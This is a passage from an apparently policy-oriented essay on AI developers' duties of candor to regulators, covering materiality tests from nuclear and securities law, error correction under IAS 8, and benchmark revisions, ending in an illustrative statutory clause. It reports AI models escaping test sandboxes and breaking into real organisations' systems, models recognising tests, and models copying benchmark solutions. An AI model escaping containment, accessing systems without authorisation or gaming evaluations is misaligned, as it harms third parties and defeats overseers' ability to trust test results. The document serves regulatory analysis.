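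That August a citizens' group asked the regulator to reopen the licensing. Investigators confirmed that a fault ran through the excavations for all four reactors, but found good evidence that it was harmless. The siting rules treated a fault as "capable", and so as a danger, if it had moved in the past 35,000 years or repeatedly in the past 500,000, or if it met either of two other criteria. Saprolite, a fragile weathered rock that any movement would have damaged, lay above the bedrock. Geologists found no damage and concluded that the fault had not moved for at least 500,000 years.

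VEPCO could therefore argue that the truth would have changed nothing. A licensing board rejected that argument in September 1975. It found 12 material false statements and fined VEPCO $60,000, the maximum $5,000 for each. The board held that a statement was material if a member of the regulator's staff "would, or should, consider it" in reaching a conclusion, even if the statement did not change that conclusion. It judged materiality from the viewpoint of a technical expert, although the citizens' group had wanted it to ask what an ordinary reasonable citizen would consider important.

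The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) itself ruled in November 1976 that a company could be liable without knowing that its statement was false, and that silence on a major licensing issue could count as a false statement. Materiality depended on whether a reasonable staff member should consider the information in doing their job. The NRC counted seven false statements and reduced the penalty to $32,500.

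Both sides challenged the ruling in court, the citizens' group partly because it thought the penalty was too mild. In *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), the Fourth Circuit upheld the whole ruling, although all the parties had agreed that VEPCO believed its statements. The court also agreed with the NRC that a consultant's opinion was not a false statement, because the consultant had investigated adequately and sincerely held it. But the court found nothing in the ruling that would protect a company that disguised a false statement as an opinion.

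### What the regulator's own staff knew

The word "should" in the NRC's test mattered because some of its staff had known about the fault and done little. In 2011 POGO, a watchdog group, sent the NRC a copy of a Justice Department memo from May 1977. According to the memo, agency staff confirmed the fault in June 1973 but by 20 July still didn't intend to ask for the hearings to be reopened. The Justice Department decided it could not prosecute VEPCO, largely because the company could have called those officials to testify that they knew about the fault and chose not to halt construction.

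If the test had been what the staff actually did, their inaction would have helped VEPCO in the civil case too. The NRC avoided this by asking what a reasonable staff member *should* consider. An AI authority will need the same test if its officials are overworked, inexperienced or too close to the companies.

The memo also casts doubt on the agreed account that VEPCO intended no deception. It records that the company decided not to make a voluntary statement because the regulator might withhold a permit if the fault became a substantive issue. If the memo is right, VEPCO itself thought the fault could influence the decision. The Fourth Circuit refused to consider the memo because the NRC had not seen it.

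In August 2011 an earthquake about 11 miles away shook the plant roughly twice as hard as its design allowed for. POGO did not claim that the fault under the reactors had caused the earthquake. But the experts had given evidence on only that one fault, and the estimate of how strongly the ground might shake was still too low.

### 10 CFR 50.9

The NRC turned the North Anna ruling into a regulation in December 1987. 10 CFR 50.9(a) requires the information that reactor operators and applicants provide to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* applies the same words to users of radioactive materials.

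The NRC explained its choices in a notice that its secretary sent for publication with the commissioners' changes (Chilk, 1987, *Staff Requirements*). Most people equated a "material false statement" with lying, and the NRC worried that companies might withhold information for fear of the label. It therefore reserved the phrase for egregious cases involving some element of intent and used the new rule for ordinary errors.

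Under paragraph (b), companies must also report information that they recognise as having significant implications for public safety. The NRC chose this wording so that companies wouldn't have to predict what it would consider material, a standard it conceded was "arguably vague". The drawback is that a company doesn't have to report information if it fails to recognise its significance. VEPCO's engineer didn't recognise the importance of the professor's warning in 1970, so his silence would probably not have violated paragraph (b). The inaccurate safety report of 1973 would still have violated paragraph (a).

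Asking whether the truth would have changed the outcome was also useful to the NRC for grading violations, once it had found that a company had broken the rule. A violation was Severity Level II, the second most serious, if accurate information would probably have led to regulatory action, such as an order to explain why the NRC shouldn't suspend a licence. It was Level III if the truth would probably have led to an extra inspection or another substantial inquiry, and Level IV if it was less serious but still more than minor. Withholding the 58% would probably be Level III, because officials would at least have asked for more tests.

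### Warnings that aren't statistically significant

A worrying result about an AI system can be material even if it could easily be chance. The Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about a cold remedy in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx made about 70% of its sales from the remedy, Zicam. Between 1999 and 2003, doctors and researchers told the company about patients who had lost their sense of smell after using it. Matrixx kept predicting strong growth, and publicly dismissed reports linking Zicam to loss of smell as unfounded. When investors sued, Matrixx argued that so few cases could not be material unless they were statistically significant, and the Court rejected that argument.

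The Court unanimously refused to make statistical significance the test for materiality. Doctors and drug regulators often act on weaker evidence, because an effect may be too rare to show up in a trial or a trial may be unethical. Reasonable investors may therefore care about such evidence too. The Court said that whether reports of harm are material depends on their source, content and context, and it didn't require companies to disclose every complaint. The warnings about Zicam came from medical experts, had a plausible biological explanation and threatened the company's main product.

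The decision is consistent with Harkonen's conviction, since he presented weak evidence of a benefit as proof and Matrixx dismissed weak evidence of harm as no evidence at all.

Suppose a developer gives 20 novices access to its model and 20 others only the internet, and asks both groups to plan the production of a pathogen. Two succeed with the model and none without it. If the model made no difference, there would be about a 24% chance that both successes fell in the group that had it. The result is far from statistically significant, but any competent official would want to know about the two successes before the model's release.

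### When a wrong probability changes a decision

If an authority knows what its options cost, it can work out exactly which errors matter. Suppose holding back a model costs society 1 unit, and releasing it might cause a harm that costs 1,000. A hold would prevent the harm completely. If p is the probability of the harm, the authority should hold the model when:

p × 1,000 > 1, or p > 0.001

| True probability | Reported probability | Right decision | Decision based on the report | Expected cost of the error |
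|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0005 | Hold | Release | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | Hold | Hold | 0 |

Releasing the model at a true probability of 0.002 has an expected loss of 2, compared with 1 for holding it, so reporting 0.0005 did damage. Reporting 0.10 when the true probability was 0.20 was an error about 67 times as large in absolute terms, but it did no damage because either figure would justify holding the model.

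An investor weighing probability and magnitude together, as in *Basic*, would rank these two errors the other way round. Going from 0.0005 to 0.002 adds 1.5 units to the expected harm, while going from 0.10 to 0.20 adds 100. This ranking suits investors because a share price can respond to any change in expected losses. But an authority that can only hold or release a model needs to know which side of the threshold the risk is on.

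The result also depends on which decision the authority faces. Suppose someone has already stolen the model, so a hold is useless, and the only remedy is an emergency programme that costs 150. The threshold for starting the programme is 0.15. Reporting 0.10 instead of 0.20 would lead the authority to reject a programme it should have started, while reporting 0.0005 instead of 0.002 would make no difference. A judge should therefore consider every decision the statement could reasonably have affected before calling an error harmless.

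### When nobody knows the threshold

The calculation was easy because everyone agreed on how bad each outcome would be. If experts instead put the harm anywhere from 100 to 100,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.01 down to 0.00001.

Reporting 0.0005 instead of 0.002 changes the decision only if the true threshold is between those two figures, which means that the harm is between 500 and 2,000. If each tenfold step in the range is equally likely, the chance of this is:

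log₁₀(4) ÷ 3 ≈ 20%

The 4 is the factor by which the developer understated the risk, and the 3 is the number of tenfold steps between 100 and 100,000. A 20% chance of changing the decision is more than enough for the *Kungys* test. But under *Therasense*, an authority with an ordinary civil burden of proof would have to show that the truth would more likely than not have changed the outcome. The chance reaches 50% only when the developer understates the risk by a factor of about 32. If the developer reported one chance in 10,000 when the truth was 30 in 10,000, the authority would still lose.

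The equal chances are an assumption, and different chances would give a different factor. But the wider the disagreement about costs, the larger the lie a developer can tell under this test.

Often nobody can state the probability either, and the dispute is about a withheld piece of evidence. Suppose three officials agree that the evidence is four times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. They also agree on the original threshold of 0.001, but they start with different estimates of the danger:

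| Estimate before seeing the evidence | Estimate afterwards | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | About 0.0004 | No, release either way |
| 0.0005 | About 0.002 | Yes, from release to hold |
| 0.005 | About 0.02 | No, hold either way |

All three officials interpret the evidence in the same way, but only the middle one would have acted differently. If evidence were material only when it changed the outcome, materiality would depend on which official got the file. Under the North Anna test, a judge would ask whether a reasonable official should have considered the evidence, and all three officials could answer yes.

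Even under that test, a judge can't settle a dispute by imagining a reasonable expert if half of the competent experts think the result means nothing. The result should then count as material as long as the other half have a serious reason to care about it. The choice between the two views belongs to the authority, and a developer that hides the result makes that choice itself.

### A score just under the limit

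A numerical limit seems to solve the problem. For example, xAI set a 50% limit on lying in the MASK benchmark, and Grok 4.1 Thinking met it with a score of 49%.

Nobody has shown that the 49% score was wrong. But if the true score had been 51%, the two-point error would have been material, because it would have hidden a breach of xAI's own framework. The same error between 30% and 32% wouldn't have hidden a breach. The 50% limit makes materiality easy to judge, but the judgment is then about compliance rather than danger. A model that lies 51% of the time is hardly more dangerous than one that lies 49%, and there's no evidence that the likelihood of harm jumps at 50%.

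The wording of a report also matters more when a figure is near a limit. These figures come from Gallagher, who calls the 49% an "honesty rate" but puts it just below the limit, so she must mean a dishonesty rate. Taken literally, an honesty rate of 49% could mean that the model lied 51% of the time, which would be over the limit. An authority should rely only on xAI's own framework and model card for these figures.

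Chance also matters more when a score is near a limit. Suppose the test had 1,000 questions drawn at random, and the model would lie on half of all such questions. It would score 49% or lower about 27% of the time. With four independent sets of questions, the chance of scoring that low at least once would be about 72%. If a company had run the test four times and reported only the 49%, the other three scores would be material even if each differed from it by only a point or two.

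The company could also argue that the limit doesn't matter. xAI had already exempted a coding model from the limit and released it with a score far above 50%. Gallagher thinks the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on their own. If an authority knew about that release and did nothing, a developer could cite *Escobar* to argue that the authority didn't care about the 50% limit. The authority can guard against this argument by saying publicly, when it lets a breach pass, that it still considers the limit important.

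### A "material" risk, "materially" misstated

The state laws make materiality harder to judge because they require it twice. Illinois, like the other two states, banned "materially" false statements about a catastrophic risk, and the risk must also be "material".

Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.0005 when its own evidence supports 0.002. It could argue that even 0.002 is too small to be a material risk, so the model posed no catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The developer's statement then could not have been about one. To rebut this, the Attorney General would have to prove that the risk was material, mostly from evidence that the developer holds and may have misdescribed, and that becomes harder the less the risk is understood.

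If courts excused false statements because the risk turned out to be small, a developer could invent its test results and escape liability whenever its model proved safe enough. The North Anna fault turned out to be inactive, but VEPCO's false statements about it were still material because the regulator needed accurate information to determine whether the fault was active.

A court can avoid the circularity by reading "material" in the definition as describing the size of the risk, and "materially" in the ban as describing how the misstatement could affect the audience's decisions. A statement would then be "about catastrophic risk" if it concerned whether such a risk exists or how large it is, just as VEPCO's report was about faulting even though the company denied there was any.

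The separate ban on misstating compliance with a framework is less affected by this problem, because the Attorney General can compare what the developer promised with what it did. But Illinois defines a framework as protocols for dealing with catastrophic risks, so a developer could still argue that a promise concerned a smaller risk and fell outside the ban. Legislators could prevent this argument by banning false statements about the likelihood or severity of the listed harms, whatever the size of the risk.

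### Should some facts always count?

Legislators could list facts that always count as material. Strauss and colleagues describe a template for this in securities law. US public companies must report major events on Form 8-K, normally within four business days. They must always report some events, such as bankruptcy, but need to report others, such as a cyberattack, only if they judge them material. An AI list might include which version of the model was tested, any result beyond a threshold in the developer's framework, and how many runs the developer left out. Under such a list, the company that withheld the 58% could not argue that the result was immaterial.

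A list can contain only what its drafters thought of. One written in 2023 might well have left out signs that a model detects when it is being tested, and developers may assume that anything left out is unimportant. The NRC acknowledged in 1976 that no set of regulations, "however carefully drawn", could cover every circumstance. Changing a list can also help a defendant. Lester Kornblith, who dissented in part from the 1975 board decision on North Anna, would have excused several of VEPCO's statements because the reporting requirements had changed between 1968 and 1973.

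A list works better when a general test covers the facts nobody anticipated. The list should also cover only errors big enough to mislead. A training-compute figure well within the European Commission's 30% margin and far from any threshold shouldn't become material just because compute is on the list.

### Should the bar be lower for now?

Another option is to lower the standard for materiality while the risk is poorly understood. A fact would be material if a competent official might reasonably want to look into it, even if they probably wouldn't act on it. This would suit a field where nobody yet knows which warnings matter.

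The Supreme Court rejected a similar standard in *TSC* because it feared a flood of trivial disclosures, and the patent office received one before *Therasense*. A small AI agency could easily miss the one important result among thousands of pages. But this objection applies mainly to omissions. A developer worried about leaving something out can protect itself by sending everything, but it doesn't need to send anything extra to avoid making false statements. Legislators could therefore set the lower bar for false statements and keep a higher one for omissions.

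The lower bar might also become permanent. Developers could fairly complain that the authority has no incentive to announce that it now understands a risk, and that frontier models will always have some poorly understood abilities. Setting a date for the lower bar to expire for each type of risk would force the authority to justify any renewal. The nuclear siting rules were also only an "interim guide", to be applied flexibly until the regulator had more experience.

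### Should there be a materiality test at all?

Article 101 of the EU AI Act has no materiality requirement. Without one, an authority doesn't have to show how accurate information might have changed its decision, and it can consider the importance of the error when it sets the fine. In a merger case, the European Commission was able to fine Facebook for inaccurate answers about its acquisition of WhatsApp, even though accurate answers would not have changed the Commission's approval.

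But every wrong date and rounding error would then be a violation, and companies would have to trust officials to ignore the trivial ones. An authority that disliked a developer could always find a violation. Engineers would also have good reason to refer every question to a lawyer, and inspectors would lose much of what they now learn by talking to engineers.

That objection is weaker for formal written questions, which are the only ones Article 101 covers. The authority has shown that it wants the information by asking in writing, and the developer has time to check its answer. If the Commission formally requests every virology score and a company leaves out the 58%, arguing about whether the score was important would waste time. But an engineer who tells an inspector in conversation that the test had 200 questions, when it had 198, should still be able to reply that the error made no difference.

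## Correcting and updating claims as understanding changes

An engineer who misstates the number of test questions can quickly correct it. It is harder to decide what a company is obliged to do when a claim it made months ago no longer fits what people know.

Suppose the head of research tells the inspector in March that the model scored 31% on a virology test with 100 questions. By June the company thinks the figure should be higher, for one of these reasons:

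- Someone copied the wrong number into the briefing, and the model had really scored 41%. The statement was wrong when the head of research made it.
- The company has trained the model further, and it now scores 45%. The statement was right, but the system changed.
- A reviewer has found ten mistakes in the test's answer key. The model had answered seven of those questions correctly, so it deserved 38%. The method of measurement improved.

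A duty to correct covers the copying mistake, and a duty to update covers the further training. The faulty answer key is harder to classify. It is still true that the system scored 31% on the test, but the claim that it can answer about 31% of these questions was wrong all along, though perhaps nobody could have known.

### Errors and estimates in accounting

Company accounts are full of estimates, such as how many customers won't pay their bills, so accountants have rules for correcting and updating them. The international standard, the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 8 Accounting Policies, Changes in Accounting Estimates and Errors*, defines an error as a misstatement or omission that comes from misusing, or failing to use, reliable information. The information must have been available when the company approved the accounts, and the company must reasonably have been expected to obtain it. Errors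 include arithmetic mistakes, oversights and fraud.

A company that finds a material error must restate the old figures as if the error had never happened. If new information changes an estimate, the company keeps the old figures, uses the new estimate from then on, and discloses the size and nature of the change. Switching to a better measurement technique counts as a change in estimate unless the company did it to fix an error.

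Under this test, the 31% figure was an error if a staff virologist had emailed the test team about the faulty answer key in February, or if ordinary proofreading would have caught the mistakes. If the mistakes were found only because a much stronger model checked the key in June, the company has revised an estimate rather than corrected an error.

IAS 8 also forbids hindsight. A company correcting an old figure for employees' sick leave must ignore a severe flu season that came afterwards. The same rule is useful when later events seem to support a claim. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are a good reason to accept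 the rating in March, but they can't show that Anthropic had enough evidence for it in February.

The accounting rule fits candor duties less well for disclosing changes. Shareholders get new accounts every year, so they soon see a revised estimate. An authority may have only one report on a model, and if the developer merely uses the better figure "from then on", the authority could rely on the old one indefinitely. IAS 8's test is better suited to deciding whether anyone was at fault, and materiality to deciding whether the authority needs to be notified.

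### METR's fitting mistake

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it calculates time horizons. It assumes that a model's chance p of completing a task falls smoothly as the task gets longer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply its success rate falls. METR meant to choose the h and β that best fitted the results, but its code also penalised large values of β, which made the curves slightly too flat. For the strongest models, the flatter curves fell to 50% success at longer task lengths, which made h too high. METR (2026) found that removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

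The mistake had the opposite effect on the 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five. This horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a flatter curve, with a lower β, makes it shorter. If h is 12 hours, raising β from 0.6 to 0.7 lengthens the 80% horizon from about 71 minutes to 99. A developer that reported a strong model's 50% horizon had therefore probably overstated its ability, while one that reported only the 80% horizon had probably understated it. A safety authority has more reason to want to know about an understatement.

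METR's mistake was an error under IAS 8, because METR had its own code and could have checked that it matched the described method. A developer that had quoted METR would not have made an error under the same standard. METR publishes its analysis code, but nobody would expect a company to audit an outside evaluator's statistics before quoting them. The developer would have made an error if its own staff had noticed the penalty and kept quiet.

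METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so a 20% change makes little difference to someone who was given the interval. If the developer reported the interval, it could mention the change in its next scheduled filing. If it reported only a single number, or if a limit in its safety framework lies between the old and new figures, it should tell the authority promptly.

### Benchmarks with broken questions

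Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. On 11 May 2026 it posted a notice in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right and promised corrected scores after people had checked the flags. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* shows that on 12 June it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. It kept the old version available. All scores rose and rankings stayed broadly the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

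A developer that had reported an old FrontierMath score had probably understated its model's ability. Mathematics isn't among the harms in the state AI laws, so most developers would have nothing urgent to tell a state agency. But if a developer had used a low score to argue that its model couldn't do advanced research, it should rerun the test and send the new result. Between May and June it had no better figure to send, but it could have told the agency about Epoch's notice, and it should not have quoted the old score to anyone without mentioning that notice.

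The same old score could be an error for one developer and a changed estimate for another, depending on what each knew. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so it could inspect problems that its rivals never saw. If its staff had found the mistakes and the company had kept reporting the uncorrected score, that would have been an error. There is no public evidence that this happened.

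When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, it left developers with no corrected figure. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement for an older test in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, while admitting that it was "not perfect". It withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In an audit of the 731 public tasks, AI agents and a researcher had found 200 broken ones, and software engineers had found 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks at about 30%.

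The flaws distort scores in both directions. Some tests reject working code because it doesn't match details missing from the task description, and others accept code that does only part of the task. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.

A developer that had reported 80.3% reported the score truthfully and can't supply a better one. Its obligation now depends on how it used the score. If it only listed the score among many others, it can just stop presenting it as sound evidence. If it told an authority that the score was a reason to classify a model as low-risk, it should say that the reason no longer holds and explain what it relies on now. The second case could easily arise, because OpenAI says that such results inform its safety decisions.

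It is less clear whether developers should have known about the problems earlier. OpenAI wrote that flaws like these have recently become much easier to find, which supports treating the change as a new estimate. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A developer that knew this and kept citing its score on the benchmark without a warning would have a weaker excuse.

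### When tests turn out not to be isolated

Suppose a company tells an authority, "We run our hacking tests in isolated environments," and later finds out this isn't true. Its duty to correct the statement could begin when the first anomaly appears, when the company suspects a problem, or when it confirms one.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives real dates for all three. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that this prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, which were also supposed to be isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests involving an outside partner's environment and had then gained unauthorised access to the systems of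 three real organisations.

The earliest incident was in April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found signs of internet access, and suspended all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified all three incidents, and on 27 July it told the organisations and its partner.

A duty to notify in April would be unworkable if nobody had noticed anything. But the evidence was in the test transcripts, so the information was available in IAS 8's sense. It is harder to say whether a company should have found it sooner. Once Anthropic looked, it found all three incidents in about a day, which suggests that a routine check would have taken little effort, but OpenAI's disclosure had just shown it what to look for. A company should at least investigate an anomaly that someone does notice.

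The best time to tell the authority is when the company suspects that a claim is false, provided there is some way to separate a serious suspicion from a passing worry. One sign of a serious suspicion is that the company changes its own behaviour. A company that halts all its cyber tests because they might not be isolated shouldn't leave the authority believing that they are. The notice could be short: "We told you in March that our tests were isolated. We have found signs of internet access, stopped the tests and started a review. We will report again on Friday."

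Waiting for confirmation would have made only a day's difference at Anthropic, but at Epoch a month passed between the first notice and the corrected problems. An investigation into whether a model had sabotaged research could take much longer. A company also controls the pace of its own investigation, so a duty that starts at confirmation gives it a reason to go slowly.

The main objection to the earlier trigger is that some suspicions will be wrong, and a company might delay halting its tests to avoid reporting a suspicion. An authority can reduce the risk of delay by treating early notices as provisional and not penalising companies for false alarms. A company also risks far more by continuing tests that it suspects are attacking real organisations than by sending an embarrassing notice.

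The date of the notice doesn't depend on whether the March claim was false from the start. The claim was false if the test environment already had internet access in March, but if the partner opened the connection in April, the claim was true and then became outdated. It may take the company weeks to find out which happened, but it can warn the authority straight away.

### How the nuclear regulator treats corrections

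Under 10 CFR 50.9(b), a reactor operator must notify the NRC of significant information, including information significant to national security, within two working days of identifying it. If Anthropic had been under such a rule and had recognised the problem's significance on Thursday 23 July, it would have had until Monday 27 July to notify the regulator. Paragraph (b) doesn't apply to information that another rule already requires the operator to report.

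The NRC's Enforcement Policy has long given companies a reason to correct their mistakes quickly. If a company finds and fixes a mistake before the NRC has relied on it or asked about it, the NRC generally takes no action over the original statement. If the correction comes later, the NRC normally takes some enforcement action. A company that finds a mistake and doesn't correct it can expect the NRC to treat the original statement more seriously.

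The policy also covers submissions that were accurate when the company made them but that new information or an advance in technology later shows to be wrong. The NRC normally won't cite the company if it corrects the submission when the new knowledge becomes available. Under the same rule, a company that reported the 31% on the virology test would face no penalty, but it would be expected to send the 38%.

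The NRC is more lenient about errors in unsworn oral statements, because people speaking in a meeting have less time to check their facts. Unless the speaker was at least careless about the truth, the NRC normally acts only if a company official gave it significant information that was wrong. It also considers how much the speaker should have known, how formal the conversation was and whether the NRC could reasonably rely on what was said. But it can act on an innocent oral mistake if it sent the company a transcript or summary containing the error and the company didn't correct it in good time.

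An AI inspector could easily copy that last practice. The same day, she would send the head of research her notes of the four statements and ask for corrections within a week. An honest speaker could then add that the compute figure left out reinforcement learning. If the company let the figure stand, it could no longer blame the omission on the pressure of a live conversation.

Paragraph (b) depends on the company recognising that information is significant. AI developers can avoid that conclusion more easily than reactor operators can, because so few of their results have an agreed meaning. A duty for AI should therefore also list events that require a notice whether or not the company considers them significant, such as the withdrawal of a test that it used to justify a release.

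### A developer "may" amend its report

Illinois takes a much weaker approach to incident reports. Under the text the Illinois General Assembly passed, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If it discovers more after filing, it "may" file an amended report but isn't required to.

A report written in three days is bound to be incomplete, and a duty to amend it for every new detail would take up time that engineers need for the incident itself. This is a reason to require amendments only when the new information is material, rather than to make them all optional. With "may" in the text, a developer could report that a model had escaped for an hour, learn a week later that it had been out for a month, and not tell the state. The ban on misleading statements might not help, because the report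 may have been honest and reasonable when the developer filed it.

The same Illinois Act requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement of addresses, owners and contacts whenever there is a material change, but does not require the developer to update its account of a model that got out of control.

The Act covers changes to the model itself better. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version, which works as a duty to update. But nothing in this part of the Act applies if the model stays the same and a better test shows that it is more dangerous than the developer thought. The regular summaries of risk from internal use could reveal some of these dangers, because each summary is a new statement that must be accurate when the developer sends it.

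The incidents Anthropic disclosed might not have required a report even if the Act had been in force. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the other definitions in the Act are also narrow. If no report was required, a company that had described its tests as isolated would have had no incident report to amend. A separate duty to correct the earlier description would cover such cases.

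### Correcting and updating in securities law

American courts distinguish between the duties to correct and to update more sharply than the state AI laws do. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit said that the duty to correct arises when a company makes a statement about past or present facts that it believes is true, then discovers information showing that the statement was untrue when made. The company must then correct it within a reasonable time.

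Unlike IAS 8, this duty to correct doesn't depend on whether the information was available at the time. If a developer sincerely told investors that its model couldn't write working malware, and a new technique later showed that it could have all along, the developer might have to correct the statement even though nobody was at fault. A duty of candor to an authority should work the same way, because the authority needs the truth whether or not anyone is to blame.

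Courts are more divided over whether a company must update a statement that was true when made but has since become outdated. The Seventh Circuit rejected such a duty in *Stransky*, while the Third Circuit accepted a narrow one in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats* (1997). Quaker had told investors that it aimed to keep its debt in the upper 60s as a percentage of total capital, then negotiated to buy the drinks company Snapple, a purchase that would raise the figure to about 80%. The court held that a jury could find Quaker should have updated its guideline.

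A duty to update earlier statements makes more sense when it is owed to safety authorities than to investors. Investors know that a company's position changes daily, and can see that a statement is old. An authority often can't tell that a developer has retrained a model or connected it to new tools. A developer shouldn't have to report every such change, but it should have to report one that makes an earlier assurance untrue.

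Correcting what a company told one audience can also show that its statements to another were misleading. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and did not mention the dragging. According to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), the full account reached the public only after California suspended the company's permit. In March 2025 a federal court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and let investors pursue key claims. A developer that amends a confidential incident report should therefore check whether its press statements and investor filings need the same correction.

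### A timeline for one claim

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how these duties could work over several months. Blockchain News reported that METR first put the model's 50% time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The later dates come from the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and from its March analysis. The entries marked "invented" assume that the model's developer had given the figure to a state agency. The last column describes what a sensible duty would require, which is more than the state laws require now.

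| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | METR publishes 14.5 hours | Nothing, because it has made no statement |
| 24 February (invented) | The developer tells the agency that METR's estimate is 14.5 hours | The interval, the date, and METR's warning that the model had outgrown its tasks |
| 3 March | METR fixes its mistake, and the estimate falls to about 12 hours | Stop using 14.5 hours and send the new figure with the next regular filing, or within two working days if the change crosses a limit |
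| 20 March | METR shows that leaving out its public tasks would give 7 hours 11 minutes | No correction, because METR did not adopt this method, but any new statement should mention how much the choice of tasks matters |
| 8 May | METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable | Tell the agency that the upper part of the interval means little |
| 1 June (invented) | The developer's engineers get much better results from the same model with a new harness, and the company restricts access while it checks | A provisional notice within two working days, because the company has acted on its suspicion |
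| 22 June (invented) | Repeat tests confirm that the model can complete much longer tasks than the developer reported | The new results and method, with an explanation of which earlier statements they replace |
| 10 July (invented) | The developer trains the model further and deploys the new version | New test results for that version, without rewriting those for the old one |

The developer should leave the February statement in its records, with a dated note pointing to the correction. If it overwrote the old figure, nobody could later judge whether the statement was fair at the time.

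The June results alone don't show that the developer did anything wrong in February, because that depends on whether it could reasonably have tried the new harness then. If the harness didn't exist yet, the developer has an improved measurement to report. If its engineers had already used the harness in January and seen the better results, the February statement was misleading from the start, and a prompt notice in June would not change that.

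## Writing the duty and testing it on sample statements

Legislators who want a duty of candor for AI developers have to turn these distinctions into rules that engineers can follow and courts can apply. The clause below is an illustration, not the text of any law or bill. "The Authority" means whichever agency receives the statements.

### An illustrative clause

1. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement to the Authority, or in a document that this law requires. In civil cases, words mean what a competent outsider would most likely take them to mean, unless the developer had already published a narrower meaning.
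2. A measured quantity is false if it misses the true figure by more than the Authority's margin, or leaves out something that the Authority's counting rules include.
3. A test result is false if the test did not produce it under the stated conditions. It is misleading if the developer omits a condition or another result that would change a competent reader's conclusion.
4. An opinion or forecast is false if the speaker did not hold it, or supported it with an untrue fact. It is misleading if the developer omits facts that undercut the basis a competent reader would assume it had. It is not false merely because other experts disagree.
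5. Every written statement must give its method, conditions, uncertainty and date, and any disagreement that the developer knows of among the people who did or reviewed the work. Words such as "low" have the meanings in the Authority's schedule of risk words.
6. A developer must directly answer a specific written question. It may answer "We don't know" if it explains what it did to find out.
7. A matter is material if a reasonable official should consider it in doing their job. Some matters are always material: which version of the model the developer tested, whether a figure crosses a limit in the law or the developer's framework, the number and results of any runs left out, and signs that the model recognised a test.
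8. A developer must notify the Authority within two working days if it learns that a statement was or has become materially wrong, or if it changes its own conduct because it suspects this. The duty applies even if nobody was at fault.
9. A developer that breaks this clause must pay a civil penalty unless it shows that it took reasonable care. The Authority may waive the penalty if the developer corrected the error before anyone relied on it. A person who makes a statement knowing that it is materially false or misleading commits a crime.
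10. An official who receives an unsworn oral answer must send the developer a written note of it the same day. If the developer corrects the note within five working days, it owes no civil penalty for the answer.

### Reasons for the main choices

The clause has separate rules for quantities, test results and opinions because a margin of error suits a compute total but not a rating such as "very low". A claim's category depends on what would settle it, so "We believe we used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP" still counts as a quantity.

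Because the fields are required, any omission leaves a visible blank. The disagreement field covers only people who did or reviewed the work, because someone at a large company will always disagree. It should require a description of the disagreement but no names, because engineers may otherwise stop putting their doubts in writing.

The sanctions get heavier as the fault gets worse. Anyone who makes a material error must correct it. Careless developers also pay a civil penalty, which a court should set near the maximum if they were reckless. Only people who acted knowingly face prosecution.

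In a letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, three industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive. They asked for at least 60 days to fix a violation before any penalty. The clause deals with real paperwork errors by covering only material ones and excusing companies that took reasonable care. But with a 60-day right to cure, a company could rely on a careless claim to release a model, then correct the claim two months later without penalty.

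The margins, risk words and list of material facts should be in regulations that the Authority can change. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025) made this point about federal law, which can take years to amend even when everyone agrees on the change. ARI, an advocacy group, thought this mattered less in states like California, whose legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year.

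The rule for oral answers follows the nuclear regulator's practice. A company faces no penalty for a mistake in conversation if it corrects the mistake when it sees the note, but a knowing lie is still a crime.

### Six statements

Suppose a company makes these six statements, and an investigation later establishes the facts that follow each one.

Measured quantities:

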